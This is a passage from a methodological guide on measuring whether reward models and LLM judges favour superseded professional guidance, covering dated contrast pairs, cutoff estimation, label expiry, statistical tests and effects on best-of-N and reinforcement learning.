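If the sign stays the same, the result is harder to interpret. A change in margin from −1.5 to −0.5 is in the right direction, but the old answer still wins after the guideline changes. The model may reflect the revision but also strongly favor the old answer's wording. A margin of exactly −1.5 on both dates would suggest that the model does not use the date. Recording the size of each margin as well as the winner is therefore useful, even though a summary such as date sensitivity uses only the winners.

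There is some reason to expect reward models to ignore the date. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question from maths problems and had reward models score the solutions alone. The scores changed little. When one of these models chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy across four test sets was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. Changing the numbers in the question affected the scores much more, so the model did react when the question and solution visibly disagreed.

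These reward models learned from labels of correct and incorrect solutions, not from preference comparisons. Also, a maths solution often repeats most of the question's content, while an answer about passwords may not repeat the date, so leaving the date out of the prompt would remove more information. Still, Xu and colleagues' result suggests that a date in the prompt might affect the score more if the answers also mention when the rule applies, so testers could write some pairs with that detail and some without.

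#### Separating the rule from the date label

The label swap used on judges carries over easily, because it only requires a choice between two answers. The tester adds a line to each answer saying when someone wrote it, and scores the pair twice. Let m₁ be the margin when the new answer has the later date, and m₂ the margin when the old answer has it. If the two influences simply add up, then

effect of the rule = (m₁ + m₂) / 2

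effect of the label = (m₁ − m₂) / 2

With m₁ = 1.4 and m₂ = −0.6, the rule contributes 0.4 and the date label 1.0. The model scores the new rule slightly higher, but putting a recent date on the old answer reverses the ranking. The 0.4 attributed to the rule still includes the effect of any difference in wording, so the tester should run the swap on date controls too.

Finally, the four judges in the RFC study had both abstracts, while a scalar reward model normally sees only a prompt and an answer. Testing the reward model with only those inputs measures what it learned in training, which is the right test for staleness. A tester can also paste the old and new guidelines into the prompt to see whether the model uses them, but should report those results separately. A model that ranks the answers correctly only when it has the documents would still be out of date wherever the developers don't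 supply them.

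## Building evaluation sets ordered by date

Contrast pairs, date controls and decoys can show that a reward model prefers an old rule, but not when the problem began. To find that out, a tester needs pairs for many rule changes, spread over several years and sorted by date. These pairs show how recent a change has to be before the model starts getting it wrong, which is a clue to whether the problem comes from the labels or the base model. New comparisons should help if it comes from the labels, but may not be enough if it comes from the base model.

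### What the timing of a fall suggests

The two most important dates in a reward model's history are the base model's training cutoff, when its training text ends, and the day the developers stopped collecting preference data. Suppose these are December 2023 and March 2025, and the tester groups the contrast pairs by the publication date of the new rule. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the correct answer higher.

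| Publication of the new rule | Could the base model have read it? | Could annotators have applied it? | Likely explanation if accuracy starts to fall here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2023 | Yes | Yes | The rule was rare in the training text, or older labels outweighed it |
| December 2023 to March 2025 | No | Yes | The labels did not make up for the gap in the base model |
| After March 2025 | No | No | The labels had kept the model up to date until collection ended |

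The date a rule takes effect can also matter. A legislature might pass a rule in October 2023 that takes effect in January 2025. The base model's training data could include the new rule, but most of the text on current practice would still describe the old one. An evaluation set should include some rules that were published before the training cutoff and took effect after it. If the model gets these wrong but handles other rules published in the same months correctly, the drop in accuracy is tied to when the rules took effect rather than when they were published.

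A fall in 2024 could have several causes, and testing one reward model rarely shows which is responsible. Comparing two reward models that differ in only one of the dates is more informative. If adding later comparisons to the same base model moves the fall to a later date, the labels are the likely cause. If switching to a newer base model with the same comparisons moves it, the base model is the likely cause. Christian and colleagues' Llama and Gemma reward models share their comparisons, but their base models differ in much more than the cutoff.

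### The dates each item needs

The change record already holds each rule's publication date. Each test item needs five more entries, shown here for the password pair. The last three dates are made up.

| Date | Password item | What a tester can learn by sorting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 9 March 2026 | Whether the model switches rules at the right time |
| Validity period | Old answer: June 2017 to July 2025; new answer: from 31 July 2025 | Which answer is correct on the question date |
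| Writing | 5 October 2026 | Whether the item could have been in the training data |
| Last expert review | 6 October 2026 | Whether errors cluster among items nobody has checked recently |
| Expiry | 6 April 2027, or NIST's next revision if that comes first | Which items to set aside until someone reviews them |

To compare reward models of different ages, the tester can sort by the gap between two dates:

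gap = publication date of the new rule − end of preference data collection

A rule from June 2025 has a gap of three months for the model above, but minus three months for a model whose developers collected comparisons until September 2025. If both models start to fail at a gap of about zero, the end of collection is a more likely cause than anything specific to one year's rules.

Each evaluation item should also include details about its subject. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, extracted 32,155 recommendations from guidelines issued between 2015 and August 2025. They stored each one with its issuing institution, date, country, specialty, strength and level of evidence. The eight answering models they tested recognised 71–90% of the recommendations when these came up in a conversation, but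 could name the source guideline only 4–30% of the time. Asking a model which guideline version it is following is therefore unlikely to work.

### Comparing versions of the same recommendation

Accuracy can fall from one year to the next because the later questions are harder. Suppose a reward model gets 90% of questions about dose changes right and 60% of those about changes in strength, whatever their date. If dose changes make up 80% of the questions for 2019 and 20% of those for 2025, its accuracy falls from 84% to 66% even though the model has not become outdated.

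In Tan and colleagues' collection, most of the Australian recommendations concern internal medicine, while the American, British and German ones are spread more evenly across specialties. An evaluation set from a year with many Australian guidelines would therefore test rather different knowledge from a set from a year with few.

Using successive versions of the same recommendation avoids much of this problem. For example, France's standard corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. A tester can write one prompt, change only the tax year, and pair each year's rate with the next one. The topic and wording stay the same, so neither can cause a difference in results between 2018 and 2021. Rounder or better-known rates may still be easier, so the set needs many series.

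### Gradual decline or sharp drop

Guan and colleagues sorted the 721 questions of their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, by the year of the newer guideline, from 2008 to 2026. They asked each question with the options in three different orders and fitted a line to each answering model's yearly averages. The models did gradually worse on more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, while older ones have had years to collect citations.

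This is decent evidence against a complete break at the cutoff, but it could miss a modest one. The 721 questions average about 38 a year over 19 years, and an accuracy of 70% on 38 questions has a margin of error of about 15 points. Each year also covers different guidelines, so differences in topic may explain some of the slope. The finding that models recall historical guidance much less well than current guidance is firmer, because that comparison kept the same questions and changed only the year and the correct option.

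#### Moving the question date

In Guan and colleagues' year-by-year test, GPT-5 switched to the new recommendation at the right time in 3.6% of cases, little better than GPT-4.1's 1.8%. The percentages fit a sample of 55, so these are probably two cases and one. GPT-5's answers followed no coherent pattern in 78% of cases. In 53% of cases, MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, agreed with both the old and the new recommendation in every year.

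The design also works well for reward models. The tester scores one contrast pair many times, moving the date in the prompt forward a few months each time, and records the date at which the reward margin changes sign. The sign should change once, from negative to positive, on the date the new guideline takes effect. A reward model can't accept both answers, as MedGemma did, because the margin compares them directly.

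#### One guideline and several models

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a study from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, did find a sharp difference in accuracy by training cutoff. The study tested models on 363 multiple-choice questions drawn from the differences between two versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline, dated 25 August 2021 and 26 June 2023. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training ended before the newer version came out, did much worse than the models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B all scored above 90%.

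The study attributes the gap to the period the training text covered rather than to parameter count. But the later models are also more capable in general, which could explain part of the gap. Adding recommendations that were the same in both versions of the guidelines would test this. If the older models did as well as the newer ones on those, the training cutoff would be the better explanation.

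The two results are compatible because Guan and colleagues held the model fixed and compared many guidelines, while the COVID-19 study held the guideline fixed and compared models. A model may learn one rule within weeks of publication and another only after years of citations. Each rule would then show a sharp step at a different time, and averaging hundreds of rules would produce a slope. COVID-19 treatment was also among the most discussed medical subjects of its time, so models probably learned those changes unusually quickly.

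### Benchmarks built from German and French law

A dated evaluation set needs questions about older versions of the rules, as controls, as well as questions about recent changes. *Asking For An Old Friend* includes both. Of its 312 questions on German statutes, 115 concern amendments after 1 November 2024, 113 need an older version of a provision, and 84 need several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

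The date usually appears only in the facts of the case. In one question, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to the termination of a lease. The objection is valid because it has not needed a handwritten signature since 1 January 2025. Changing the date to February 2024 would reverse the answer, so the two versions can serve as a date control.

A language model drafted the questions, and legal experts rejected 385 of the 697 drafts, often because the amendment was only editorial or the case came out the same way under both versions. Testers who use a model to draft dated items should expect similar losses. Of the 312 questions that passed, 39 tested the same amendment as another question, so the set has fewer than 312 independent changes.

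| Answering models | Questions | No sources | Web search | Retrieval limited to the relevant date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | After the cutoff | 24–40% | 47–63% | 83–87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 | Older version needed, one provision | 35–50% | 40–64% | 44–81% |

The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct legal conclusion. These figures probably overstate how well the models know the law, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer that a model could guess. On the post-cutoff questions without sources, ChatGPT-5.1 got full marks for applying the right version of the law only 14% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only 5%. Different models answered the two groups of questions, so we can't tell from the two rows whether outdated knowledge is a bigger problem than a preference for new law. Someone testing a reward model should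 give the same model both kinds of question.

#### Three retrieval conditions in French tax law

Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, collected 32,436 versions of articles from French tax codes. The earliest dates from 1938, and some will not take effect until 2031. The researchers wrote questions about values that had changed, such as a tax-free allowance in a particular year, and scored eleven models' answers to 209 of them. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both the right article and the right value. The models averaged 3.0% without sources, 2.7% with the current text of the right article, and 98.3% when a search system found the article and supplied the version valid on the date in the question.

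The two low scores largely result from how the researchers chose the questions. They dropped any question that one of the models had answered correctly in four attempts without sources. They also required that the current text no longer contain the correct value, which holds for 208 of the 209 questions. The 3.0% is therefore not an estimate of how often models get French tax law right. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that the questions are answerable and that the models can read an old provision when they have it.

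Keeping only the rule changes that a reward model gets wrong would be a mistake in a set meant to measure how common staleness is, because almost any model of the same generation would then look badly out of date. A set filtered this way is still useful for checking whether a remedy works.

The researchers also avoided LLM judges and checked article numbers and values with simple text and number matching. They argue that a judge that has learned the current value may accept it in an answer about 2018. This caution matters most when the judge has no answer key. The German benchmark used a judge but gave it the reference answer, and the judge's scores agreed well with a legal expert's on 192 answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A scalar reward model needs no judge, because its scores for two answers can be compared directly.

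### A dated test of trained preference models

The closest evidence from trained preference models comes from the reward models behind Meta's chat characters. Nie and colleagues trained four models on comparisons collected in 2024, each with a later cutoff date, and tested each model on every batch of comparisons. The table gives accuracy on static chats, in which annotators judged the last reply of an existing conversation.

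| Comparisons up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Every model scored above 70% on the batches it had trained on and roughly 55–60% on later ones. When the annotators themselves chatted with the characters, accuracy on later batches was 50–55%. Nie and colleagues built all the models on Llama 3.1 70B, so a change of base model doesn't explain the pattern. Accuracy fell according to when the preference data was collected, and the drop appeared in the next batch, 25 days later.

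The September model did as well in December as in October, which is easier to explain by differences between the conversations in each batch than by a steady drift in annotators' tastes.

These annotators chose the more engaging reply, and no official rule changed between batches, so the table is weak evidence about outdated guidelines. But it shows how to lay out a test, with one row for each version of the reward model and one column for each period.

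A side experiment from the same project suggests that noisy labels can hide real differences in such a table. Three annotators judged each pair. When scored against a single annotator's labels, the untrained baseline reached 59.0% and the trained scalar models 58.9–60.2%, so training seemed to have almost no effect. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the baseline scored 66.8% and the trained models 70.6–71.0%. Judgments based on professional rules depend less on taste, but a second expert's review would still be worth the cost.

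### Estimating an undisclosed cutoff

Sorting by cutoff is only possible if the tester knows the cutoff, and developers don't always disclose it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from a model's knowledge of the news. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers checked them by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could have reliably answered in advance, about seven for each week. The same language model scores the tested model's answers from 0 to 2 against the correct ones.

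An algorithm then looks for dates at which the average score shifts. In the usual form of this method, it chooses the dates that minimise

Σ (score − average score of its segment)² + β × number of shifts

A segment is the stretch between two shifts. Each extra shift makes the first term smaller but adds a penalty of β, so the algorithm adds a shift only where the scores actually change level. The table compares the results with the cutoff each developer declared and the cutoff stated in the model's output.

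| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Estimated shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |

Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff is unreliable, and even a declared cutoff can be months later than the point where the model's knowledge becomes sparse. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two shifts may have learned from different material in different phases of training.

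The early shifts may have another cause. Thirteen of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a shift between 12 and 26 February 2023. So many developers are unlikely to have ended a phase of training in the same fortnight. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the developers may have used similar web data that becomes sparse around then. Before treating a shift as a model's own cutoff, a tester should check whether unrelated models have it too.

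Refusals also affect the estimate, because developers may train a chat model to decline questions about recent events even if it knows the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions after its second shift. A scalar reward model can't decline or answer questions, so the tester can instead pair the correct answer with a false one of the same form, such as two dates for the same event, and record which scores higher. Accuracy should drop to about 50% where the model's knowledge ends. If the base model is available, running the original test on it too would help show how much of that knowledge came from the base model and how much from the preference data.

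A model's knowledge of professional guidance may end earlier than its knowledge of the news. On average, ten news outlets had covered each of the selected stories, while a revised guideline might appear only on one society's website and in a journal. The estimated cutoff is therefore better treated as the latest plausible date for the model's knowledge of guidelines than as the date by which it has learned every rule.

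### Leaked items and expired labels

A leaked item is one that appears in a model's training data. Leaks raise a model's scores on old items but not on new ones, which can make the model look outdated. *LiveMedBench* (2026) reduces this risk by adding new clinical cases every week from online medical communities. It has 2,756 cases so far, and 84% of the answering models did significantly worse on cases from after their training cutoff. The study gives both outdated knowledge and earlier exposure to the older cases as possible reasons, and the drop alone is not enough to tell them apart.

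*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with recently published case reports, which are updated twice a year with help from physicians. Both benchmarks are better suited to measuring general clinical ability than staleness, because a new case may not involve a rule that has changed and may be harder than earlier ones for unrelated reasons.

To detect leaks in a set of rule changes, the tester can write two items about each change, one written before the developers collected the preference data and one written after. Both items have the same question date and test the same rule. If the reward model gets the earlier items right much more often, they were probably in its training data. Keeping part of the set private also helps, since any published item could end up in the next model's training data.

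The question itself can also leak the answer. In the French benchmark, 84% of the questions mention the article number the answer must cite, so getting the number right is weak evidence of what the model knows. The researchers therefore reported the share of correct values separately. A contrast pair has the same problem if the prompt mentions "the new 2025 rule" and only one answer uses those words.

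Expired labels cause a different error. A label expires when another revision makes the supposedly correct answer out of date. If a reward model prefers the valid answer in a share a of pairs, and a share e of the labels have expired and now point to the other answer, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of labels have expired, a good model with a true accuracy of 90% has a measured accuracy of 82%, and an outdated model with a true accuracy of 20% has a measured accuracy of 26%. The gap shrinks from 70 points to 56. Fast-changing subjects will usually have more expired labels, so the measurement error may be concentrated in a few topics or years and look like a real fall in accuracy.

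Whether a label can expire depends mostly on whether its prompt gives a date. An undated question about the current rule needs a new label as soon as the next version takes effect. A question dated 9 March 2026 keeps its answer unless a later change is retroactive, as with the standard deduction. An expired undated item can therefore go back into the set as a date control once someone adds a date from before the latest revision and an expert rechecks the item.

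## Measuring the preference for superseded answers

Each contrast pair in a dated evaluation set gives two results, one for a prompt dated after the guidance changed and one for a prompt dated before. Three measures summarise them. For pair i, with prompt xᵢ, the reward margin is

mᵢ = r(xᵢ, new answer) − r(xᵢ, old answer)

The old answer wins when the margin is negative. Over n pairs, the old-answer rate is

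R = (pairs with mᵢ < 0 + ½ × pairs with mᵢ = 0) / n

Date sensitivity is the old-answer rate on date controls, where the old answer is correct, minus the rate after the change, where it is wrong:

D = R_before − R_after

A perfect reward model has an R_before of 100% and an R_after of 0%, so its D is 100 points. A model that always picks the old answer, always picks the new answer, or guesses has a D of 0, so any report of D should include both rates. For scalar reward models, the report can usefully include the average of m_after − m_before, because a fixed preference for one answer's wording cancels out in the subtraction.

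### The study behind date sensitivity

D adapts a measure from Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They studied answering models that receive retrieved documents, and asked whether a model stops relying on a document once its advice no longer applies. Their "applicability gap" is

G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

where R is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer, first while the evidence for it is valid and then after something has replaced it.

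The test used 50 changes in guidance for which official sources clearly show when the old recommendation stopped applying. A model received the old evidence, a question and two possible answers, once with a date before the change and once with a date after it. Only the date differed. Two further versions also stated when the evidence stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

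| Model | Gap, date only | Gap, end date in a sentence | Gap, end date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 points | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Llama-3.1-70B switched from the old answer to the new one in 7 of 50 cases with only the date, and in 47 with the sentence. The larger models could apply an end date but rarely inferred from the dates alone that the evidence had lapsed.

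These are older models, and none was acting as a reward model. Each also had the old recommendation in its prompt, which probably made the old answer more likely. A scalar reward model normally isn't given such a document, so its D could be higher or lower. The extra sentence saying when the old rule ended is still worth borrowing. If D is 10 points with the date alone and 80 with the sentence, the reward model can use an end date but hasn't learned this one. If D stays at 10, stating the change doesn't help.

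Ahmed and colleagues also measured how often an outdated document makes a model change a correct answer to a wrong one, using 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without any document. On the medical questions, one outdated document with a neutral heading made 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers wrong and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. An instruction to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers. A current document almost never made a correct answer wrong. Anyone testing an LLM judge with a retrieval system could compute the same conditional rate, since the ordinary old-answer rate doesn't separate what the judge had already learned from the effect of the documents.

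### Comparing margins between reward models

A margin of −0.8 from one reward model can indicate a stronger preference than a margin of −2.0 from another, because the two models may score on different scales. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes any constant the model adds to both, but it does not correct for scale.

Margins from different reward models may not be comparable. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes a scale parameter of 1, which would in theory make every margin the log odds of an annotator's choice. Those odds depend on how far the annotators agree, so the same two answers could have a margin of 2.2 in one model and 1.1 in another. Long training can also inflate margins, and developers sometimes rescale scores afterwards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises a separate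 calibration step before treating scores as probabilities.

The old-answer rate avoids the problem because it uses only the sign of each margin. To compare strength of preference, the tester can divide each margin by the reward model's own spread:

zᵢ = mᵢ / sᵢ

*DARC* (2026) standardises scores in a similar way, using the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all the candidate answers to a prompt. The two answers in a contrast pair are not enough for this, because the standard deviation of two scores is always |m|/√2, so every standardised margin would be 1.41 or −1.41. sᵢ is better computed from the scores of, say, 16 ordinary answers to the same prompt, using the same answers for every reward model. If sᵢ is 0.4 for the first model above and 4 for the second, their margins become −2 and −0.5.

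### Ties and answer order

Scalar reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, but LLM judges often declare a tie if the prompt allows it. Ties commonly get half credit. *CSPF* (2026) also gives half credit when software cannot parse the judge's output, which seems unwise here. A judge that was otherwise perfect but gave no readable verdict on 20% of pairs would appear to have an old-answer rate of 10%. It is better to count unreadable verdicts separately. It is also better to report the share of ties separately, because calling a current and an outdated dose equally good is an error, though a milder one than preferring the outdated dose.

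The order of the answers doesn't affect a scalar reward model, which scores each one separately, but an LLM judge reads both together and may favour one position. When *LLMAdBench* (2026) swapped the order of the answers, eight judges failed to reverse their verdicts correctly 31% of the time on average, and the best failed 24% of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistency ranging from 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 76% for Llama3-8B. Newer judges aren't reliably better, as *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no position bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong preference for the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5.

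The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives a simple way to separate the two influences. A verdict counts as +2 if the first answer is much better, +1 if it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, and −1 or −2 if the second is better. If v₁ is the verdict with the new answer first and v₂ the verdict with the old answer first, then

preference for the new answer: q = (v₁ − v₂) / 2

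preference for the first position: b = (v₁ + v₂) / 2

A judge that finds the first answer slightly better both times has q = 0 and b = 1, so its verdicts reflect only position. The sign of q replaces the sign of the margin. The method treats the five verdicts as evenly spaced and can mislead near the ends of the scale, where a verdict cannot move any further.

For judges that only name a winner, *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps a preference if the judge picks the same answer in both orders and otherwise chooses one of the two at random. Counting each inconsistent pair as half a win for each answer gives the same average with less noise. Under either rule, a judge that always picks the second answer gets an old-answer rate of 50% on both dates, as does one that guesses, so the share of consistent verdicts has to be reported with the rate.

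A judge's verdict can also depend on the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) warns that variation from the choice of judge, prompt and temperature doesn't shrink as the number of items grows. Running the whole test with three or four versions of the judge's prompt would reveal more of this variation than adding pairs would.

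### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a tester writes three contrast pairs for each of 20 revisions, making 60 pairs. The model prefers the old answer 27 times after the change (45%) and 33 times on the date controls (55%). Date sensitivity is therefore only 10 points, so the model picks the old answer nearly as often when that answer is wrong as when it is right.

#### How precise is the 45%?

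The textbook 95% interval is

R ± 1.96 × √(R(1 − R) / n)

which gives about 32–58%. This assumes 60 independent results, but the three pairs on one revision test the same rule. The design effect corrects for this:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here k is the number of pairs per revision, and ρ is the correlation between results within a revision. ρ is 0 if pairs on the same revision are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always give the same result. With k = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the 60 pairs give only as much information as 30 independent pairs, and the interval widens to about 27–63%.

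Writing more pairs on the same revisions adds little information. Ten pairs on each of the 20 revisions would make 200 pairs but provide only as much information as 36 independent pairs. One pair on each of 60 revisions would provide as much as 60.

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible but could easily be too low. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated a correlation of 0.74 between maths problems made from the same template, but only 0.04 between programming tasks from the same code repository. Three pairs about the same tax amount look more like the maths problems. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 20 templates, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 69% of the time.

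#### Resampling by revision

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the data. Here it has to draw whole revisions:

1. Draw 20 revisions at random from the 20, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all three pairs for each revision drawn, with both their dated versions.
3. Compute R_before, R_after and D.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

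The software library *evalci* (2026) includes a function for this. When several revisions come from one document, such as an act of Congress or a guideline update, resampling by document is safer.

Resampling still gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. In Qiu's experiment, it reached 93% coverage with 20 templates and 85% with 10. An alternative is to estimate ρ from separate pilot data and multiply the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. For accuracy on a single attempt, this worked better, with 93–98% coverage on the more concentrated samples, but it failed for a measure based on 16 attempts. A tester who has already run the same pairs on other reward models could estimate ρ from those results.

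Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook formula, with an adjustment for grouped questions that tripled the standard error on one reading test. But Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that its intervals are too narrow on small test sets, even with the adjustment. If the old answer wins in none of 20 independent pairs, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 0% to 16%. For grouped items, they recommend a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate. Few tests of professional guidance will have hundreds of independent revisions, so their advice seems safer here.

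#### Is the 10-point difference real?

The two rates come from the same 60 pairs, so the tester has to compare each pair's results on the two dates. Suppose the pairs divide as follows.

| | Old answer wins after the change | New answer wins after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Old answer wins on the date control** | 21 | 12 |
| **New answer wins on the date control** | 6 | 21 |

McNemar's test uses only the 18 pairs whose winner changed with the date. Twelve changed in the right direction and six in the wrong one. If both directions were equally likely, the statistic

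χ² = (12 − 6)² / (12 + 6) = 2.0

would be at least this large about 16% of the time (p = 0.16), so the difference could well be chance. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test and favour this one or the "mid-p" version over the exact test, which is too cautious. For these data the mid-p version gives 0.17 and the exact test 0.24.

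All these versions assume independent pairs. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which faced the same problem with several questions per patient, reproduces an adjusted formula by Durkalski and colleagues:

χ² = (Σ dₖ)² / Σ dₖ²

For revision k, dₖ is the number of changes in the right direction minus the number in the wrong direction, divided by the number of pairs. If the 18 changes come from 18 different revisions, the test statistic is still 2.0. If three come from each of six revisions, it falls to 0.67 and p rises to 0.41. The ordinary test gives p = 0.16 in both cases.

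The same test can compare two reward models on the same pairs, with the second model taking the place of the second date.

#### Many subgroups

Splitting the results by type of change, profession or year creates many chances for a false positive. Testing 12 independent subgroups at a 5% threshold each gives a 46% chance of at least one statistically significant result, even when the model has no real differences.

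One standard correction, Holm's method, limits the chance of any false alarm. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The other, the Benjamini-Hochberg method, limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It finds the largest rank j at which the j-th smallest p-value is no more than j × 0.05/12, and accepts the results with the j smallest p-values. If the three smallest p-values are 0.003, 0.006 and 0.011, and the rest are large, Holm accepts one finding and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts three. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for subjects that need closer study, while Holm suits a public claim that a reward model is out of date on a particular subject. Either correction has to cover every subgroup the tester examined, including those left out of the report.

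### Staleness or general weakness?

A reward model with an old-answer rate of 45% may favor old rules, or it may just be bad at judging professional advice. Pairs of answers about guidance that hasn't changed help distinguish these explanations. In each pair, one answer follows the rule and the other makes a plausible error.

Suppose two reward models both have an old-answer rate of 45%. On unchanged guidance, the first prefers the wrong answer 40% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The first model is weak in general, with an excess of only 5 points on changed rules. The second has an excess of 35 points, which suggests staleness.

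In a related comparison, Ahmed and colleagues found that all 12 of their answering models did better on medical reversals from years before the models were trained than on recent ones. GPT-4o, for example, scored 100% on the older reversals and 76% on the recent ones. Ten of the 12 differences remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The two sets contain different questions, though, so the recent ones may also have been harder.

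Comparisons using unchanged guidance have a similar limitation, because the tester often has to invent the wrong answer. As a second check, the tester can pair the current answer to a changed rule with an invented one, such as the $15,500 deduction. If the current answer loses to the old one in 45% of pairs but to the invented one in only 12%, the reward model's general weakness explains little of its preference for the old answer.

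### From preference to output

An old-answer rate measures how often the reward model scores the outdated answer higher when the tester supplies both answers. Whether users see outdated answers also depends on how often the policy model writes them and how the system uses the reward model's scores.

Take best-of-N sampling, and suppose that each sample has a probability p of being outdated, independently of the others. If the reward model always scores an outdated answer above a current one, the system returns a current answer only when all N samples are current:

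P(outdated answer returned) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.1 and N = 16, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A policy model that is right in 90% of its individual samples would therefore still give outdated advice in about 81% of its selected answers.

| Samples (N) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated answer returned | 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |

This is the worst case, and a reward model that merely fails to notice outdated answers does far less harm. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, analyse a scorer that only accepts or rejects answers. Suppose it accepts a share a of outdated answers and a share c of current ones, and the system picks at random among those it accepts. For large N, the share of outdated answers returned approaches

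p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·c)

Agrawal and colleagues prove the case where c = 1. If the reward model accepts every answer, users get outdated answers 10% of the time, the same as without a reward model. If it accepts 90% of outdated answers but only 20% of current ones, users get outdated answers 33% of the time.

Real scores vary within each group, so neither formula is exact. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the choice as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Outdated answers could score lower on average and still be selected at large N if their scores are more spread out. The most direct check is to run best-of-N on real samples and have an expert count how many of the selected answers are outdated.

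In reinforcement learning, the size of the margin matters as well as its sign. A common form of training rewards high scores but penalises the policy model for moving away from its starting point. At the theoretical optimum, which real training only approximates,

new odds of an outdated answer = old odds × e^(−m/λ)

where m is the reward margin and λ the strength of the penalty. Suppose 10% of answers are outdated at first and every outdated answer leads by 0.5, so m = −0.5. With λ = 0.5, the share rises to 23%. With λ = 0.1, it rises to 94%. Even a perfect ranking doesn't guarantee good training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for best-of-N but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

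### Weighting by harm, and where to set the pass mark

An old-answer rate counts every failure equally, although an outdated drug dose can injure someone and an outdated password rule is mostly a nuisance. A weighted rate takes this into account:

R_w = Σ wᵢoᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where oᵢ is 1 if the old answer wins after the change and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight for possible harm. Suppose 6 of the 60 pairs in the worked example have a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 1. If the 27 failures include all six serious pairs, the weighted rate is 71%. If they include none, it is 24%.

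Specialists should set the weights before anyone sees the scores. They would need to consider how bad the outcome could be, whether it is reversible, and whether a professional is likely to catch the error. How often people ask the question matters too, but it is better to record that separately, because otherwise a rare and fatal error could get the same weight as a common and trivial one.

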